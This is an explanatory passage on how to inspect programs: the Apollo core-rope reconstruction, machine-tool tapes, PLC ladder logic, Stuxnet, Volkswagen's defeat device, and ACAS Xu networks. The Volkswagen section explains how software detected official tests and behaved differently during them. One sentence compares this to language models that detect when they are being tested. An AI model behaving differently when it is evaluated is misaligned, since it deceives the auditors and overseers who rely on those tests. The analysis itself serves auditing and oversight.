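For some missions, including Apollo 14, neither a rope nor a listing was available. Apollo 14's lunar module ran a version called Luminary 178, which Stewart reconstructed over several months from the programs for Apollo 13 and Apollo 15, the experimental program Zerlina and a large collection of memos about the changes between versions. He had to write only six lines from scratch. The reconstruction's checksums match those in an MIT engineering drawing that covers every lunar module rope of this family the factory made. The reconstructed program has also completed a simulated landing.

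A 15-bit word has only 32,768 possible values, and a matching checksum can't rule out errors that cancel each other. But a random mistake would rarely leave even one checksum unchanged, and the memos independently describe what the changes should be. The project has therefore probably recovered the program word for word, as it claims.

The checksums are less informative about what changed within a bank. Virtual AGC reconstructed Comanche 45, a command module program for Apollo 10, and its checksums match the ones in NASA's records. Two weeks after starting, Stewart moved a label he had added in bank 17 to bank 16, because new evidence linked the difference in bank 17 to another documented change. The published code marks the label as arbitrary and possibly unnecessary in the original program.

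Written records also proved more reliable than people's memories. Allan Klumpp, one of the programmers, kept two listings that he believed were of the software flown on Apollo 11 and Apollo 17. Virtual AGC found that both were of versions from just before the ones used. James Kernan, who was in charge of assembling the lunar module's software for Apollo 11, gave a detailed account of a last-minute correction to the version that flew. The documents suggest that he was remembering the correction of Luminary 96 instead.

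The project is still missing Apollo 9's lunar module program, Sundance 306. Only one of its six modules is available, so Stewart replaced the other five with modules from earlier versions and adapted the code to work together. The reconstructed program flies simulated Apollo 9 missions without trouble, but he may never know how closely the five replacements match the modules that flew unless a full list of the original checksums turns up.

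## Factory machines: recorded motions, punched tape and ladder diagrams

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a block to shape a part. In the early twentieth century, a skilled machinist usually guided the cutter with cranks and levers, working from a drawing. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to control the cutter with tape, called numerical control and record-playback. In the history *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, because somebody worked out every movement on paper before punching it into the tape. Noble compares record-playback to the later player pianos, which reproduced a recording of a pianist's performance.

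### Recording a machinist

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, began working on record-playback in 1946 and demonstrated it the following year. A machinist would make one part in the usual way while a tape recorded the tool's movements. When the tape was played back, the machine would repeat them on a new piece of metal. The engineers did the machining for the demonstrations themselves, and they didn't tell the union about the project.

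This program came from a demonstration rather than written instructions, much as in modern imitation learning, but the tape could only repeat the one part it had recorded.

*Programming control system* (Google Patents), the patent that GE's engineers filed in 1949, describes the magnetic tape recording for a lathe, which spins the metal while a tool moves along it and in towards its centre. One track recorded the tool's movement along the metal, another recorded its movement towards the centre, and a third held a steady reference signal that rose and fell 400 times a second. The signals on the first two tracks rose and fell in the same way, but their timing shifted relative to the reference as the tool moved. Engineers call this shift the phase and measure it in degrees, with 360 degrees for one full cycle.

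In GE's system, a movement of 0.075 inch shifted the signal's phase by a full cycle, so a thousandth of an inch shifted it by 360 ÷ 75 = 4.8 degrees, and 0.030 inch by 30 × 4.8 = 144 degrees. During playback, a circuit compared the phase on the tape with the phase for the tool's actual position. If the tape gave 144 degrees and the tool gave 134.4, the tool was 9.6 degrees, or 0.002 inch, short, and a motor moved it until the difference disappeared. The machine could reproduce the recorded movements to within a thousandth of an inch.

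An inspector with the right instruments could have measured these phases, but a single reading didn't give a position. A movement of 0.105 inch shifts the signal by 504 degrees, which is one full cycle plus 144 degrees, so it looks the same as a movement of 0.030 inch. The inspector would have had to count cycles from the beginning of the tape. The machine's reading was ambiguous in the same way, so the operator had to put the tool at a known zero point before starting the tape.

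The shape of the part was also spread over several tracks. *Recorded motor control system*, a patent Clarence Johnson filed in the same year, describes a lathe controlled by three magnetised wires. Johnson notes that no single wire's pattern matches the outline of the finished part, which the three wires produce together.

Even a complete list of positions would have left out much of what an inspector needed to know. Suppose a drawing specifies a shaft one inch thick, with a tolerance (permitted error) of 0.001 inch where the shaft fits into a bearing and 0.020 inch everywhere else. A machinist would cut the bearing surface carefully and the rest quickly, but the tape would hold only a single path, with no record of which parts needed more precision.

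The tape also recorded movements without the reasons for them. Peaslee considered it an advantage that the tape captured adjustments machinists made without thinking, such as moving the tool slightly to make up for wear. But on the tape, such an adjustment looks the same as a slight taper specified in the drawing, and if the next tool wears more slowly, the same movement will cut too deep. Noble criticises the designers for overlooking how much conditions could vary between runs.

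A digital recording would have had the same problem. In 1944 Lloyd Sponaugle, an inventor in Ohio, applied for a patent on a recorder that would mark the tape for every 0.002 inch of movement, for instance by punching a hole. Anyone could have worked out the tool's path by counting the holes, but they could not have learned from them what the machinist was trying to do.

### Measuring the part

The practical way to check a recording was to measure the part, which machinists did anyway as they worked. GE's engineers said a mistake could be erased from the tape and recorded over. The engineers also wanted to stop the tape whenever the machinist paused to measure the part or look at the drawing, but at first they had trouble restarting it in step with the machine.

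Even if the first part was good, the shop also had to measure a part made by playing back the tape, because playback could add errors. This is a conduct check, and it works much better here than for most programs, because a recorded tape has no combinations of inputs to try. The tape sends the tool along the same path every time, so one finished part tests the whole program.

Measuring one part didn't test every condition in which the program would run. A harder batch of metal, a worn tool or a warmer workshop could spoil the next part, so the shop had to keep measuring samples.

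### Numbers on punched tape

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, was using a computer to calculate points along a curve when he began to think it could also position the cutting tool. In 1949 he persuaded the US Air Force to pay for the idea and passed most of the research to MIT, whose engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. A perforated paper tape took the place of a model of the part, according to a *Scientific American* article from that year quoted in Make:'s *Punch Tape Programmable Metal Mill from 1952*.

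The programmer worked out the cutter's path from the drawing and broke it down into hundreds or thousands of instructions. The tapes used a numerical code, but written in words, a very short program might look like the one below. X is the distance to the right in inches and Y is the distance up. The program cuts around the outside of a plate that extends from 1 to 4 in X and from 1 to 3 in Y, using a cutter half an inch wide.

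1. With the cutter raised, go to X 0.75, Y 0.75.
2. Lower the cutter.
3. Cut to X 4.25, Y 0.75.
4. Cut to X 4.25, Y 3.25.
5. Cut to X 0.75, Y 3.25.
6. Cut to X 0.75, Y 0.75.
7. Raise the cutter.

The numbers give the position of the cutter's centre, which has to stay a quarter of an inch outside the plate. The plate's right edge is at X 4, so the cutter goes up that side at X 4.25.

Suppose the programmer swaps two digits in line 5 and writes Y 2.35. The cutter will slope down across the plate instead of moving straight along the top, and will take more than 0.8 inch off the top left corner. A reader who knows that the plate is a rectangle can find this mistake before anyone cuts metal. The plate's sides are all horizontal or vertical, so each cut should change only one of the two numbers, but the faulty line changes both.

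Reading the program won't reveal every mistake. If the workshop fits a cutter 0.4 inch wide, the cutter will leave an extra 0.05 inch of metal on every side, and the plate will measure 3.1 inches by 2.1 even though the program is correct. Like a recording, the program's lines contain no tolerances or reasons. But somebody wrote them from a drawing, so a reader can trace each number back to that drawing.

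In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) describes a conversation in which two managers at a Connecticut plant agreed with him that their operators often read the coded tape to see what was coming, partly to catch programming errors that might spoil the work. Programmers still had to try out each new tape on the machine and then correct it, which was tedious. With record-playback, the machinist could make these corrections while recording.

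Calculating the numbers was slow, so from 1956 MIT's engineers developed APT, a programming language that let a computer do more of the work. MIT's 1959 television programme *Automatically Programmed Tools* explains how much data processing lay between the engineering drawing and the paper tape. An inspector now had to check both the APT program, which was meant for people to write and read, and the tape that controlled the machine, because a fault in the translation could turn a correct program into a wrong tape. Noble writes that the system remained "erratic and unreliable" for a long time. Companies using APT also treated information about it as secret. Programmers had to sign out the manuals and were not allowed to take them home or discuss the contents with outsiders.

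The difference in readability depended on how a tape was made, not on whether it was paper or magnetic. In the Numericord system of the mid-1950s, as Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back* describes, a device converted the paper tape into a magnetic one for the machine to read. GE sold a magnetic-tape control whose manual at first said that customers could make tapes either at the machine or with a computer. An inspector might not have been able to tell the two kinds apart, but the computer's tape was made from a list of numbers, while the only other record of a tape made at the machine was the machinist's memory.

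### Why numerical control won

GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, and numerical control became the standard method. Noble argues that one of the main reasons was managers' desire to take control of production away from machinists. Machinists in many shops set their own pace, and employers had been trying to stop them for decades. In early 1946, shortly before the automation project began, machinists at GE led a strike that closed all the company's plants. With record-playback, the machinist who made the tape would still have decided how fast to cut and how many cuts to take. Numerical control gave those decisions to a programmer in an office.

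Noble relies heavily on what people in the industry told him. Holmes and others remembered a visitor to the demonstrations who wanted a machine that would do what he said rather than what he did. Earl Troup, who worked on applications at GE, said numerical control put management in charge of the machine, and asked why management shouldn't be. The Connecticut managers first told Noble that operators couldn't write their own programs because the work was too difficult. When he objected that operators already did much of what programming required, one manager admitted that the company didn't want them to write programs.

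A British study provides similar evidence, although it covered only six record-playback machines. Erik Christenson, a technical consultant to the Trades Union Congress, looked at automatic machine tools in 1968 and found that machinists had kept their old pay scale and control of the process only where firms used record-playback or other forms of manual programming.

There were also technical reasons to prefer numerical control, many of which Noble reports himself. The Air Force wanted complex parts that required a machine to control four or five directions of movement at once. No machinist could do this by hand, so there was nothing to record. The motors' control system introduced small errors twice, during recording and again during playback. If the machinist guided the tool by tracing a template, the tape also copied the template's errors. Some visitors thought a system with about 200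 electronic tubes was too complicated for a factory floor. Holmes and his colleagues had ideas for meeting several of these objections but ran out of money before they could carry them out.

Funding also gave numerical control an advantage. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install and maintain more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories.

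Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs, so the Air Force's complicated parts don't explain why ordinary workshops did without record-playback. A more mundane reason, he says, is that most of these workshops never heard of it. GE dealt only with machine-tool builders, who had little interest in a device that made their existing designs obsolete.

In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the industry, disputed Noble's account of what happened next. Kuttner wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that it worked only under an experienced machinist. He cited an estimate by the National Machine Tool Builders Association that such shops had about 90 percent of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book and also found parts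 of it overstated, replied by citing a 1983 survey that found 60 percent of the machines in plants with more than 100 employees. Kuttner accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting.

The Air Force's requirements and money are enough to explain why aircraft companies chose numerical control. They explain less well why nobody developed the simpler system for everyone else. The remarks about control are more useful evidence on that question, although Noble collected them some thirty years after the demonstrations.

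The dispute matters for inspection because managers could take over the programming only if the program was in a form that someone other than the machinist could write and read. An outside inspector also needs the program in that form. The same form let the operators in Connecticut check the office's work.

### Ladder diagrams

Many factory machines have to respond to buttons, switches and sensors instead of following a fixed path. Until the late 1960s, engineers usually controlled them with relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. To change what a machine did, an electrician had to rewire the relay panel. The programmable logic controller, an industrial computer introduced at the end of that decade, replaced the relays with a stored program.

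People could write this program as a ladder diagram, which imitates the drawings electricians used for relay circuits, so plant electricians could read it without learning a conventional programming language. Two decades later, GE Fanuc Automation's *Series One/One Plus User's Manual* (1988) still called the approach "familiar" and used a motor starter to introduce it.

A simple program for starting and stopping a motor has two rungs:

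```
|--+--[ START ]--+--[/STOP ]-----( RUN )----|
|  |             |                          |
|  +--[ RUN   ]--+                          |
|                                           |
|-----[ RUN   ]-----[ GUARD ]----( MOTOR )--|
```

Square brackets mark conditions and round ones mark results. Conditions in a row must all hold, while only one of two parallel branches has to. A slash means the signal must be off. RUN is therefore on if START is on or RUN was already on, and nobody is pressing STOP. MOTOR turns on if RUN is on and a switch shows that the safety guard is closed. Many times a second, the controller reads its inputs, works through the rungs from top to bottom and sets its outputs.

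RUN is both a condition and the result in the first rung, which gives the circuit a memory. When the operator lets go of START, the lower branch keeps RUN on until somebody presses STOP.

| Event | RUN | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses START | on | on |
| Operator releases START | on | on |
| Somebody opens the guard | on | off |
| Somebody closes the guard | on | on |
| Operator presses STOP | off | off |

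The fourth event reveals a dangerous fault. When a worker opens the guard to clear a jam, the motor stops, but it restarts as soon as the guard closes, without anybody pressing START. An electrician could find this by noticing that the guard's contact appears only in the second rung, so opening the guard doesn't turn RUN off. Moving the contact to the first rung fixes the fault.

Testing every combination of signals could miss the unwanted restart. START, STOP, GUARD and the remembered state of RUN have only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, so a tester could try them all. But the restart happens when RUN and GUARD are on and the two buttons are off, which is the same combination as when the motor is running normally. Only the order of events distinguishes the two cases, so the tester would have to think of opening the guard and closing it again.

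An electrician could also misread a ladder diagram by taking its resemblance to relays too literally. If two relay circuits lead to the same motor, either can start it, but when two rungs of a program set the same output, the later one typically overrides the earlier one on every pass, so the earlier rung may have no effect. A printer attachment for the GE Fanuc controllers could print the ladder diagram and a table of the outputs in use, which would have helped someone looking for such conflicts.

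The reader also needs to know about the wiring outside the controller. In the example, the stop button sends a signal when somebody presses it, so if its wire breaks, the button does nothing. Electricians usually wire stop buttons the other way round, so that either pressing the button or breaking the wire cuts the signal. The programmer then has to remove the slash from the diagram, which makes the motor appear to run only while somebody holds STOP down.

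### Keeping track of changes

Rewiring a relay panel took time and left physical evidence, which helped protect against unnoticed changes. Programmable controllers did not offer this protection. The GE Fanuc Automation manual, for example, has instructions for altering, inserting or deleting a single element of the program.

Suppose a faulty guard switch keeps stopping the motor. A technician deletes the GUARD contact from the second rung to keep production going and forgets to put it back. The machine looks the same, but it can now run with the guard open.

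The usual defence is to keep an approved reference copy of the program and compare it with the one in the controller. In 1988 the copy might be on an audio cassette. The GE Fanuc manual recommends saving the finished program to cassette as a permanent record and includes a procedure for verifying a program. A rung-by-rung comparison would show that the guard contact was missing.

A cryptographic hash is quicker to compare and, unlike the checksums of the Apollo core ropes, catches changes designed to cancel out. But a mismatch shows only that something is different, which could be the missing guard contact or a timer set to 11 seconds instead of 10. Engineers can therefore compare hashes routinely and examine the programs in detail when the hashes differ. If the factory had approved the original two-rung program, neither method would find its restart fault.

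Comparing the whole memory isn't practical, because it contains counts and timer readings that change as the machine works. Engineers have to decide which values belong to the approved program and which may vary. Some settings can also come from outside the program. The GE Fanuc controllers had an attachment with thumbwheels, or small numbered dials, for setting timers and counters, so two machines with identical programs could behave differently if somebody had turned a dial on one of them.

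Access rules reduce the number of changes that need explaining. The GE Fanuc controllers had a password that restricted use of the programming functions. They could also keep the program on a memory chip that only a special unit could write, which restored some of the protection of fixed wiring. But a password shared by a whole shift doesn't show who made a change. The factory also needs a log that records the person's name, the reason and the approval for each change.

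Somebody has to update the reference copy after every approved change. Otherwise the next comparison will report that change as a discrepancy, and if this happens often, staff may start to ignore the reports.

Gambling regulators use the same method on a large scale, as in Ontario's slot-machine checks. An inspector in a casino with 2,000 machines needs only a list of approved numbers to compare with the numbers each machine displays.

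This check relies on the machine to compute the number, so someone could install a fraudulent program that displays the approved value without computing anything. Inspectors can avoid this by removing the memory chip and reading it with their own equipment.

Factories face the same problem when engineers inspect a controller with the software they normally use to program it. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, made engineers' programming software display an unaltered program while the controllers ran an altered one. A reliable check therefore needs an independent way to read the installed program. Engineers could use a second computer that has never been connected to the plant's network, but it would still get its copy of the program from the controller, and a controller that an attacker has altered deeply enough could send back the approved version. Reading the memory chip directly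 avoids this, but the factory may have to stop the machine to do it.

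## Volkswagen's engine software

Volkswagen concealed part of its engine software from the regulators who tested its cars, much as the people behind Stuxnet concealed their changes from the engineers who ran the machines. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of using software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving. These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

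The software was an explicit program, but it passed official tests for years because regulators measured the exhaust in a laboratory using a published procedure and did not read the program.

### What an engine control unit does

An engine control unit is a small computer that runs the engine. It repeatedly reads sensors that measure conditions including engine speed, air pressure, coolant temperature and accelerator pedal position. From these readings it calculates when to inject fuel and for how long, then operates the injectors and valves accordingly.

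The engine software also runs the pollution controls, most of which have drawbacks. *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of Volkswagen's software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes three ways to reduce a diesel engine's nitrogen oxides. Sending some of the exhaust back into the engine works well but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. A storage catalyst traps the nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds, after which the engine has to burn a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clean the catalyst. The third method injects urea into the exhaust from a tank that somebody has to refill.

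A carmaker can therefore save fuel or urea, or reduce wear on the filter, by letting the car emit more nitrogen oxides. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the required standard was 120,000 miles.

Bosch made the control units and wrote their code. Carmakers adapted the code to each model by setting constants, such as temperatures, times and the points on a curve. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of the code. The control program consisted of Bosch's code and the carmaker's constants, so somebody who read only the code could not have predicted what a particular car would do.

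### What counts as a defeat device

In US law, a defeat device is a part of a car's design that makes the emission controls less effective under conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially covers, for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for protecting the car against damage or accidents.

A defeat device can be simple. From 1991 to 1995, some Cadillacs switched to a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Testers didn't detect the increase because they ran the official test with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

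European law uses similar wording, but courts disagree about what it means. Cockerill (2026), the judge in a High Court case in London brought on behalf of about 1.6 million claimants, says the law defines the term defeat device "less than helpfully". According to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026), she ruled that a device qualifies only if it detects an official test and is meant to make the emission controls work better during the test. The European Union's Court of Justice has interpreted the term more broadly.

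The court examined 20 sample vehicles and found unlawful devices in one Mercedes model and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*. Cockerill accepted that if her interpretation was wrong, a majority of the sample would contain unlawful devices. Lawyers on both sides were considering appeals. An auditor could know exactly what a car's software does and still be unable to say whether it is legal, although Volkswagen's device would be unlawful under either interpretation.

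### The road study

European researchers had run road tests on diesel cars and measured emissions several times the limit, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how diesel cars performed on American roads. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports results for three cars, labelled A, B and C. Cars A and B had the same two-litre engine, but A had a storage catalyst and B used urea. Car C had a larger engine and also used urea. The team put a portable gas analyser in each car and measured the exhaust continuously on up to five routes in California. The table shows each car's average nitrogen oxides as a multiple of the US limit of 0.043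 grams per kilometre.

| Route | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and the car's emissions averaged six times the limit.

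Cars A and B easily passed the official test on rollers in California's certification laboratory. A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre, about half the limit, and B emitted 0.016, just over a third of the limit.

The road tests themselves are unlikely to explain the gap. None of the cars showed a fault code. When the team ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments on car B, it gave 0.015 grams per kilometre against the laboratory's 0.018, a far smaller difference than the one between laboratory and road. The official test includes a cold start, which raises emissions, while the road tests began with a warm engine. The city route in Los Angeles followed, with small changes, the streets that engineers had used to develop the official test. Car C, also a diesel, stayed close to the limit on most of these roads.

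Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested, for example, that car B might have too small a catalyst, or inject less urea so that its owner could refill the tank less often. They also warned against generalising from three cars. They kept the makes anonymous, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that A and B were Volkswagens. Car C was a BMW.

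### From the road test to an admission

The study showed regulators a discrepancy but did not explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. They and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the high emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device.

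Road tests had shown that something was wrong, and Volkswagen admitted it under the threat of losing sales. Outsiders still had to read the program to learn how it worked. Daniel Lange and Felix Domke, an independent researcher who later joined Contag's team, were the first to publish technical details.

The affair involved many more cars than the American ones. The last of the larger criminal trials opened in Braunschweig, Germany, in November 2026 and concerns more than nine million vehicles, according to cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre*.

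### How the software ruled out a test

Contag and colleagues traced the device to a block of logic that Bosch's documentation calls the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. One version of the block's diagram is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. The block sets a variable to 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving, and other parts of the software use this variable to choose between two sets of constants.

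During an official test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so anyone with the schedule can work out how far the car should have gone at each moment. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. The constants in Volkswagen's software included pairs of curves that gave the minimum and maximum distance for each time.

Suppose a test covers 6 kilometres in its first ten minutes, and the pair of curves for that test allows between 5.5 and 6.5. In the same time, a driver in a traffic jam has gone 2 kilometres and a driver on a motorway has gone 18. Both distances are outside the range, so neither car can be taking that test. The software had a pair of curves for each of several tests, and it switched the car to normal mode once a trip had gone outside every pair.

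If the starting conditions were right, the car began each trip in test mode and left it only when the software could rule out a test. This limited the harm to Volkswagen when the software made a mistake. If a driver happened to stay within one pair of curves, the car ran cleaner for longer, whereas a switch to normal mode during a test might have exposed the company.

The device became more elaborate over time. Firmware (the software stored in a control unit) released for the Passat in December 2014 had ten pairs of curves, one of them loose enough to fit ten different official tests. Ordinary trips could easily have stayed within that pair, so three of the pairs had an extra check on the steering wheel, which can stay straight during a test on rollers. If the wheel was more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out the tests matched by those three pairs. California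 was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions when the company released this version.

The device resembled a back door in reverse, because the software behaved properly only on the few inputs that regulators used. Repeating the official test would have given the same reassuring result every time. Auditors face a related difficulty with language models that detect when they are being tested.

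### Searching hundreds of programs

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the device, Contag and colleagues collected firmware images, which are complete copies of the software in a control unit. Some came from car enthusiasts who modify their engines, and others from a portal that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. The researchers also found Bosch's documentation on the enthusiasts' websites. They couldn't be certain it was authentic, but they confirmed that key parts matched the code.

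Their program, CurveDiff, uses static analysis, which means that it examines code without running it. Firmware doesn't normally include the names in the documentation, so CurveDiff looks for the structure of the check instead:

1. It finds the standard routine that looks up a value on a curve.
2. It looks for two uses of this routine with the same time but different curves.
3. It checks whether the firmware combines the two results, as it would to test whether a distance lies between them.
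4. It extracts the curves and compares them with the published schedules of official tests.

The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 images. It ran out of time on 20, and another 19 failed to load properly, which left 924 (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 926). It found the device in 406 of them, or 44 percent. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the others, the constants made the range impossible to satisfy, so the code was present but could never recognise a test.

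The researchers took whatever images they could get, so the 44 percent does not estimate the share of Volkswagens with the device. Finding the curves also does not prove that a car polluted more, so the researchers checked how the firmware controlled exhaust recirculation. The device could influence recirculation in at least 268 images, and in 247 of those the constants meant that it did. Some of the 406 images dated from 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, although other conditions may have changed what the device did in those versions.

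CurveDiff took under two minutes for a typical image, which the researchers estimated was less than a hundredth of the time a laboratory test takes. But it finds only devices built like the one the researchers already knew. It could miss a check that programmers had spread over several functions, or one based on speed or engine torque rather than distance. It would also miss tricks outside the software, such as over-inflating the tyres for a test on rollers.

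A simple timer would escape it too. The researchers read the documentation and firmware of a Fiat 500X by hand and found separate logic for "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds. After 1,600 seconds, the approval logic could no longer start cleaning the storage catalyst, so the car cleaned it less often. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, but a timer can have much the same effect without detecting one.

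### How the rules have changed

Road tests make this kind of cheating harder because the test looks like ordinary driving. The European Union was preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars, using data mostly from members of the working group that was drafting the rules. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable equipment. The rules first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later cut this to 1.43 and then 1.1.

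The next set of standards, Euro 7, has applied to new models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, according to Libnanews' *Euro 7*. The standard keeps the existing limits for exhaust gases, but Halk TV's *Otomotiv sektörü Euro 7'ye hazırlanıyor* says it adds continuous monitoring of emissions during everyday driving and protection against software tampering.

In 2014 the United States required road tests only for heavy vehicles, not for cars. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding tests designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The agency declined to say what the tests would be. Carmakers still have to pass the published laboratory tests, but they can't prepare software for a test schedule they haven't seen.

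A failed road test can still leave the cause in dispute. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90 percent exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. The carmakers replied that their devices fell under the legal exceptions. European road tests also covered only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker could reduce emission controls outside those ranges. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step vehicle test procedure for finding such suspicious changes without access to the code.

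Disclosure rules are meant to establish the purpose of such changes. In the United States, carmakers must list every device that adjusts the emission controls, with the conditions it senses and a justification (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen left its device off the list. The EU has required carmakers since 2016 to give approval authorities a confidential description of their "auxiliary emission strategies". Both rules still apply in 2026. They give honest carmakers a way to defend an exception, and they make concealment itself an offence, but regulators have to compare a list with the software to know whether it is complete.

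UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates. A carmaker must keep a record of each version of the software that matters for a car's approval, with data for checking that a copy is intact. Before an update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, and go back to them if it does. Inspectors can read an identification number for the approved software, or the version numbers, through the car's diagnostic socket. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not take part in the UN system of vehicle approvals.

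These checks establish which software a car is running and whether it has changed. Volkswagen's original software would have passed them, because the defeat device was in the version the company submitted for approval. The regulation might have helped in December 2014, when Volkswagen added the steering check to the Passat's firmware. But the carmaker is the first to assess each update, and the identification number has to change only if the update leads to a new or extended approval. A company hiding a device could have described the update as minor, although it would also have had to deceive the authorities that audit its update process.

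### Should engine software be secret?

Carmakers defend secrecy partly by arguing that competitors could copy the code and constants, which take years to develop. They also argue that secrecy discourages tampering, since owners who can alter the software may switch off pollution controls to get more power. The EPA shares this concern. In *Stopping Aftermarket Defeat Devices*, a presentation for the agency, Tozzi says that such tampering undermines the EPA's programme for vehicles and engines. In July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen, the EPA opposed a proposal to let owners bypass the locks on their cars' software.

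The Volkswagen case weakens the argument that secrecy prevents tampering. Enthusiasts were already trading the firmware and Bosch's documentation, which is how Contag and colleagues got much of their material. Secrecy had not kept the software from the people most likely to alter it, while regulators approved the cars without reading it. Engineers can also build control units that run only software with the maker's digital signature, so that anyone could study the program without being able to install a changed version.

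In October 2015 the US government decided to allow owners and security researchers to bypass the locks for certain purposes, starting a year later. The decision removed a copyright obstacle but didn't require carmakers to hand anything over.

The argument about trade secrets is stronger, but it justifies keeping inspections confidential rather than having no inspections. Ontario's reviewers read the source code of slot machines without publishing it, and approval authorities could do the same for cars. A carmaker could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its software, so that a court could later confirm which program the authorities had approved.

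Courts may allow carmakers less secrecy than they would like. Before the London trial, the manufacturers blacked out the parameters and values of their emission controls in documents setting out the case. In 2025 another High Court judge found "no proper justification" for this and opened the unredacted documents to the public, according to Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*.

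Volkswagen's software would not have been easy to check even with access to it. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) puts the expert reports on the London case's 20 sample vehicles at 10,000 pages. A reviewer with only Bosch's source code would have found a block named after acoustics that compared distances with curves. The curves were among Volkswagen's constants. To see what the block was for, the reviewer would also have needed those constants for each model and the schedules of the official tests.

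## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Regulators approved Volkswagen's cars without reading their software, but developers of safety-critical flight software must show aviation authorities which requirement each line of code serves. The weights of a neural network don't correspond to separate requirements. This became a practical problem in the 2010s, when engineers tried to use a neural network to fit a collision-avoidance system for drones into a small memory.

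ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, it compares the drone's course with that of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven quantities that determine which entry applies: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A computer calculated the entries in advance from a model of how encounters develop, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Each entry still has a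 definite meaning because it scores one advisory in one situation.

The table covers 120 million situations with five scores each. Those 600 million scores take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, even after engineers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues wanted to get the table below 120 megabytes so that the system could run on older aircraft computers, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

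### From one table to 45 networks

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. In many situations the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can rank the wrong one first. The team therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72 to 74 percent to 90 to 94 percent.

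The network took up only 2.4 megabytes, but computing an answer took 50 times as long as looking one up. The team solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers of 50, and outputs the five scores. (Julian and colleagues give 45 neurons per layer, but the networks that other researchers later tested have 50.) Each network has 13,305 weights, so all 45 together have about 600,000, a thousandth as many numbers as the table.

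In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 145 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, compared with 147 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1 percent of encounters, versus 2.7 percent for the table.

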